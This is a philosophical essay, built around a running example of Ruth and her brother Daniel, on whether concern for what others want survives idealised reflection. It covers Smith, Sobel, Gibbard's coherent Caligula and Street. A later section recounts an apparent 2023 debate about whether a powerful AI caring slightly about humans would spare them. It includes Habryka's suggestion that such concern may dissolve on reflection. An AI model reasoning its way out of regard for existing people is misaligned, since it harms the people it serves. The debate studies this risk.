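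With Thornley's policy, Ruth can refuse all four offers. Once she has refused to pay £2 for A, she will never pay £4 for it, and once she has refused B for nothing, she will never pay £2 for it. The dispute is therefore about whether her earlier refusals may affect her choices now. Gustafsson compares them to sunk costs, which a rational person ignores. But people guided by sunk costs usually go against their present preferences, whereas Ruth's policy only helps her choose between things she doesn't rank. She appears to lose nothing by following it, so Thornley seems right that a capable agent could have incomplete preferences without being exploited.

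The policy doesn't fix Ruth's original rule. Thornley assumes that strict preferences are *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, but Ruth's preferences form a cycle. If she had exchanged A for B under her old rule and the shop then offered her C, the policy would make her refuse, because she likes C less than the A she gave up. But she prefers C to B, so the policy could protect her only by making her act against that preference.

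Transitivity may also be hard to keep when outcomes are uncertain. Doody considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never turns out worse. He argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. Thornley's policy may therefore protect fewer agents than it seems to, since it works only for those who can keep their strict preferences transitive when choosing between gambles.

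Ruth knows what each voucher is for, so this difficulty need not affect her. She can keep both concerns as ends and leave the three vouchers unranked. Her values still rule out a novelty mug that Owen would like less and benefit from less than the season ticket, but they don't determine which voucher she should buy.

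## Whether revision would keep the concern for others' goals

So far Ruth has only revised her opinions about three presents. She could also correct every false belief, imagine vividly how each choice would turn out, and work through all her values until none conflicted. She might still care whether Daniel and Owen get what they want, or she might find that the concern depended on something she had never examined. Vera, who cares about nobody's goals but her own, and Colin, who wants a stranger to be in pain, could go through the same process. On one well-known view, all three would end up wanting the same things.

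### Smith on where everyone would end up

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) finds two claims in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem*: that people have reasons for action only if the desires of all fully rational agents would converge, and that we can be fairly confident they would. For Smith, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes using her imagination and making her desires coherent and unified. This description doesn't mention other people, so if everyone who met it cared about others, their concern would be a substantive result, not part of the definition.

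Smith requires convergence because he thinks a reason can't depend on an accident. If Ruth had a reason to help Daniel only because of the desires she happens to have, he would call that arbitrary. His optimism about convergence comes partly from history. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, he argued that moral debate has tended to end in agreement and took this as evidence that it would continue to.

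People can converge in Smith's sense while wanting different states of the world, as long as each wants the same thing from her own point of view. Ruth and Vera agree in this sense if each wants the last slice of cake for herself. Vera could therefore converge with Ruth by wanting her own brother to succeed, without caring about Daniel. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, still finds an apparent tension between convergence and personal reasons of this kind, such as a parent's reasons to look after her own child.

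Rational agents don't have to like the same drinks either. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he treats that preference as part of his circumstances, so he can agree with a wine drinker that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel thinks this is a good answer about tastes, but points out that people don't treat all their preferences as tastes. He borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Sobel calls preferences of the second kind *ideals*. For full convergence, everyone would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the ideals, including personal ones such as wanting to dress well even if one stopped caring about clothes.

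Ruth's concern for Daniel is an ideal in this sense. When she refused the pill that would have ended it, she was deciding how she wanted to act even if she no longer felt any wish to help. Vera may regard helping people as a taste, like a taste for opera. They could agree only if one of them changed her mind, and neither has obviously overlooked a fact or contradicted herself.

Sobel also denies that reasons need convergence. Two people can argue about whether Ruth has a reason to do something, and one of them can be wrong, just as they can argue about what red wine does to the body. His own preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary, since he could be just as rational without it, but it gives him a reason to choose chocolate. Smith's view also has the odd consequence that if Ruth deliberated perfectly and then learned that one equally rational stranger had reached different desires,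 she would have no reason to help Daniel, or to do anything else. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, similarly argues that moral commitment need not presuppose that rational agents would agree. This seems right. Ruth could keep her concern after revising her own desires even if nobody else would keep it after revising theirs.

Even if everyone's desires converged, Ruth might not keep her concern for Daniel's goals. Smith's examples of what everyone might come to desire include that people flourish and that they be treated with equal concern and respect. If everyone agreed only on the first, Ruth would want Daniel's life to go well, and his getting what he wanted would matter to her only as far as it contributed to that.

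### A coherent Caligula

In 1999 Gibbard imagined an *ideally coherent Caligula*, who aims solely at making other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no muddled or conflicting aims and makes no mistakes about facts or logic. Gibbard was responding to Korsgaard's claim that anyone who reflects consistently must value humanity, but the character is a problem for Smith too.

Consistency alone doesn't rule Caligula out. Suppose Ruth ranks Owen's three gifts by giving equal weight to wants and benefit, and Colin wants Owen to do as badly as possible by the same measure, so his ranking is the reverse of hers. If his contained a cycle, hers would contain the same cycle in reverse, so if hers is coherent, his is too. A shop could drain his money through a series of trades only if it could do the same to her. Reversing a ranking also doesn't make it less simple, so Smith's demand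 for unity doesn't favour Ruth. If anything, Caligula does better on unity than Ruth, because he has only one aim.

More information might not change Caligula, because he pictures his victims' agony in detail and it delights him. Some philosophers expect cruelty to fade once a person vividly imagines what the victim feels, and in many people it probably would. But what coherence requires of a person who imagines this depends on how he responds to it. If it pleases him, coherence requires him to be disposed to bring it about.

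Sharon Street defended characters like this in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to a man Parfit invented, who cares about pain in the ordinary way except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Street thinks the many people who find it obvious that such a man is irrational, or that Caligula has no reason to torture anyone, have failed to imagine these characters properly. She thinks a character whose attitudes really did fit together would be very unlike any human being, and that we should accept that it has reason to do what its own starting values support.

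Judging whether such a character is coherent takes some care. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's observation that if the man starts to mind the pain at midnight on Monday, his Monday self is in effect scheming to make his Tuesday self suffer. The post argues for a different interpretation of the case from the two Street considers. Caligula doesn't raise this difficulty, because he wants the same thing every day.

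Street's position is easier to accept than it sounds. On her view, everybody else still has excellent reasons to stop Caligula, and Ruth can think him monstrous without thinking him confused. The imagined Caligula also tells us little about Colin. Caligula has no values that conflict with his cruelty, so making his values coherent wouldn't change it. A real Colin presumably wants other things, such as friends who trust him, and may dislike cruelty when he is the victim, so revision could start from those attitudes.

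### Smith's later view

Thirty years after his book, Smith (2024) calls his attempt to show that anything is desirable in this sense "a failure" in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. He needed convergence among all possible rational beings. If everybody alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, because there could have been people who wanted something else. Even one possible Caligula would break the convergence. This also weakens the argument from history, since agreement among human beings doesn't show that all possible agents would agree.

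Smith had hoped that argument would bring people together. As they improved their beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would follow. He now illustrates the difficulty with two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon ends up with a morality based on principles people could agree to. If one of them began from bad premises, his conclusions are worth little, but we would already have to know what is desirable to say which one did. Smith once thought he could disqualify people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he never showed how to identify them without assuming the answer.

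Smith still holds the conclusion, but his new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in getting its food from its host. An agent is something that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it, so an ideal agent has and uses those capacities to the full, and not by luck. Smith believes that moral requirements on every reflective agent follow from this. In other work he has argued that ideal agents would want to help agents have these capacities and not to interfere when they use them.

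If the revised argument worked, it would support something closer to Ruth's concern than the original did, because one of the capacities is the capacity to get what one wants. But Caligula knows the world very well and satisfies his desires in it. So Smith has to show that having these capacities fully involves caring about other agents' capacities as well as one's own, which looks like the step that egoists rejected in Nagel's argument. Caligula could also admit that he is a poor specimen of an agent and ask why he should mind, since a parasite that pitied its host would be a worse parasite, and we don't think that counts against pity.

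### Starting with a little concern

Ruth still can't tell from this what would happen to a concern she already has. In 2023, Soares, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI and rationality, argued in the comments under an essay by Soares about whether a powerful AI that cared only slightly about people would spare them. Much of their argument applies to any agent that revises its values.

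Christiano starts from the claim that people care a little about weak agents getting what they want. For example, they care somewhat about actual cows getting what they want, not just about enjoying how cows look, and about not doing things to cows that the cows would find crazy if they understood. The concern is weak, since people kill cows when it serves some other purpose. But he is confident that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

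Soares doubts that people have this concern at all. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but he would rather spend it satisfying them in a way that led the fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. His concern for the fish is mixed with his hopes for what they might become. He expects that most people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship before granting its wishes.

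He adds that the weak may never get even a small share of an agent's resources if there is something better nearby to spend it on. Suppose Ruth has £10,000 to divide between a library she loves and helping strangers with their plans, and gives the library 999 times as much weight. If every pound does as much good as the one before, she spends everything on the library. But suppose the good done by an extra pound is inversely proportional to what she has already spent there. (Formally, she maximises 999 × log *L* + log *S*, where *L* and *S* are the sums she spends on the library and the strangers.) She then does best by giving the strangers £10, a thousandth of the money. So a slight concern may lead to a small gift or, as he says, to none, depending on how the value of spending on the agent's other goals changes as she spends more. A fixed limit, such as a rule never to leave a stranger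 stranded, would protect the strangers in both cases.

Soares also objects that "what they want" has too many meanings. It could mean what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection. Someone trying to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether to let the baby grow up. A teenager with a foolish philosophy might use a granted wish to commit himself to it for life.

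Christiano replies that ordinary helpers handle this well enough by consulting the people they are helping. If the creatures hate the proposed help, the helper tries something else. A strict utilitarian might go ahead anyway, but Christiano thinks most people wouldn't, because they connect respecting someone's preferences with letting them run their own lives. He thinks a helper can avoid doing something the creatures would consider as bad as death without a full theory of what they would want on reflection. Soares answers that the creatures might approve of each change and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

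Some evidence supports Soares, since the donors of nicotine patches and the choice architects also steered people towards what they thought was better. But Christiano's point about consultation seems right for beings who, unlike fish, can answer. Daniel, for example, can tell Ruth that she has misunderstood him.

### Whether the concern depends on a confusion

Habryka granted that an agent at roughly a human level might care about the preferences of beings that currently exist, but he didn't expect the concern to keep that form after much more reflection. Words such as "agent", "existing" and "preferences" may not refer to anything an agent would still find important once it understood the world better. He compared this to a person from an earlier age worrying that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Later people stopped thinking in those terms, without ever deciding to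 be harsh to the gods. He expected that he would probably end up giving no special consideration to the minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over those that could have been alive instead. Christiano took this to be a prediction that reflection makes people impartial between actual and possible beings, much as utilitarians are. Habryka said he meant something more general, since the idea could break down in thousands of ways.

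The comparison with gods works only where someone has made a similar mistake. People who sacrificed to the gods were wrong to think the gods existed, but Ruth isn't wrong to think that Daniel exists. She might learn that "wanting" covers several things, as neuroscientists found when they separated wanting from liking in rats. She would then have to decide which of them she cares about. That would make her concern more specific, but it wouldn't give her a reason to drop it. Habryka's doubt is stronger about creatures very unlike us. He says he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and if there is no good answer, concern for what rats want may not survive in any recognisable form.

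His point about actual and possible minds is harder to dismiss, because nobody has explained very well why a possible child's satisfied wants should count for nothing. But if Ruth cares about Daniel himself, rather than about a total of satisfaction or a type of mind, then favoring him because he actually exists is not a bias she has failed to correct. Christiano doubts that people would give up nearly all their kindness to existing agents, even after long reflection.

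In the same exchange, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he could imagine deciding, on reflection, that the resources keeping him alive would be better used for something else, and that he would accept this. But he would probably still want to keep other people alive if they wanted to live. He would treat himself and them differently because their wants differ, as one would expect if a concern for what people want had survived that reflection.

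### Whether an agent can steer its own revision

Another participant replied to Habryka that an agent which cares now won't put itself through a process it can see would end in something horrifying. It will steer its revision towards an outcome it still recognises as kind. Ruth did this when she refused the pill.

But the pill's effect was known in advance. Habryka answered that he didn't expect the process to feel horrifying from the inside. He noted that many thoughtful people have reasoned their way to a utilitarianism on which only pleasure and pain matter, and that they endorsed each step, though the route appals him. Ruth could lose her concern in the same way. Suppose she still has to choose between the long trip and the shorter trip with the loan. She reflects repeatedly, and each time she becomes slightly more detached and gives Daniel's wants a tenth less weight than before.

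| Reflections | Weight on Daniel's wants | Shorter trip and loan | Long trip | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 11.00 | 10 | Loan |
| 1 | 0.45 | 10.70 | 10 | Loan |
| 2 | 0.41 | 10.43 | 10 | Loan |
| 3 | 0.36 | 10.19 | 10 | Loan |
| 4 | 0.33 | 9.97 | 10 | Long trip |

The first three reflections don't change what she does, so if she thinks only about this choice and looks one step ahead, she has no reason to object to them. Because of the fourth, Daniel loses his loan. At the start she would have counted that as a loss of 1, but by then she counts it as only 0.19, and any small benefit from the reflection, such as sleeping better, could make up for it.

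If Ruth foresees the whole series of changes, she can stop before it begins. If she doesn't, she can still write down what she cares about now and compare it with what she cares about after each change, or ask Daniel whether she seems different. The reply therefore works for agents that look far enough ahead or keep a record, but not for those that judge each step only by the values they have just acquired. The concern must also be strong enough to affect the decision. An agent that gave others' wants a millionth of the weight in its decisions might foresee that revision would remove the concern and still not prevent it.

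Steering can also go too far. If Ruth refused any reflection that might weaken her concern, she could never learn that she had been indulging Daniel at their mother's expense. She has to distinguish losing the concern from correcting it, and she must rely mostly on her present values to do so. Caligula can steer in the same way, so a value's survival through revision is no sign that it was good.

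### Caring about how the other would reflect

The participant's second reply was to Soares's worry about wishes that ruin the people who make them. The participant asked why someone who really cares about an alien's preferences couldn't also care about how the alien would want to reflect on them, since that is just another of its preferences. On this account, doing right by someone is doing what *that person* would mean by doing right by them. Someone afraid of making things worse could also leave the alien alone.

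This answers much of Soares's objection. Ruth can give weight to Daniel's own view of what he "really" wants, so she doesn't have to choose a theory of it. If he says, "Don't lend me money while I'm this excited, ask me again in a month," she should wait the month. That extends Sobel's autonomy principle from what a person wants to how he wants to make up his mind. It also answers the worry about gradual change, if Daniel has a view about which changes would mean losing himself.

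Daniel may have no opinion about how he should reflect. A baby has none, and leaving it alone is not a safe fallback. Even an adult's opinion can be vague, or can change during the reflection it was supposed to govern. Ruth might also attend so closely to an imagined, wiser Daniel that she stops listening to the actual one. If she enrols him on a teaching course because she is sure that he would rather teach than cook after ten years of thought, she replaces his decision with her forecast. He might want to find out for himself, and she can respect that present want about his own reflection without predicting where it leads.

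### Several places to stop

Both replies assume there is a fact about where a person's reflection leads. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith examines the view that what someone ought to do depends on what an idealised version of that person would want. He is drawn to this view but doubts that there is only one such version, because there are many ways to give a person more knowledge, more time and a clearer mind, and they could lead to different values. If she chooses the version she likes best, she relies on the unimproved attitudes that the idealisation was supposed to improve. Carlsmith thinks she can learn a lot from what these possible selves would say, but that at some point she may have to decide what to value instead of discovering it.

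Ruth might spend a year reading about love. If she reads Darwall first, she may come to see care for Daniel's welfare as central to love and find Ebels-Duggan's talk of shared ends rather sentimental. If she reads Ebels-Duggan first, she may come to think that Darwall's carer is too much like a nurse. In both cases she ends the year well informed and consistent, but only in the second does she still care that Daniel gets what he wants as an end. In the first, she has come to treat this concern as a means of judging what is good for him, or as part of caring about his good.

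Ruth doesn't always have to choose between the two revised versions of herself. The second would plant the lime tree rather than the plane tree because Daniel would like it, and the first doesn't mind, so the actual Ruth can plant the lime without knowing how her reflection would end. But they disagree about the restaurant. After the doctor's warning, one would help Daniel open it and the other would try to talk him out of it. Counting more versions wouldn't settle the question, because the number on each side depends on which ways of revising she includes. She can listen to both versions' arguments, but she will have to decide which one she is willing to become, and she will already care what Daniel wants when she decides.
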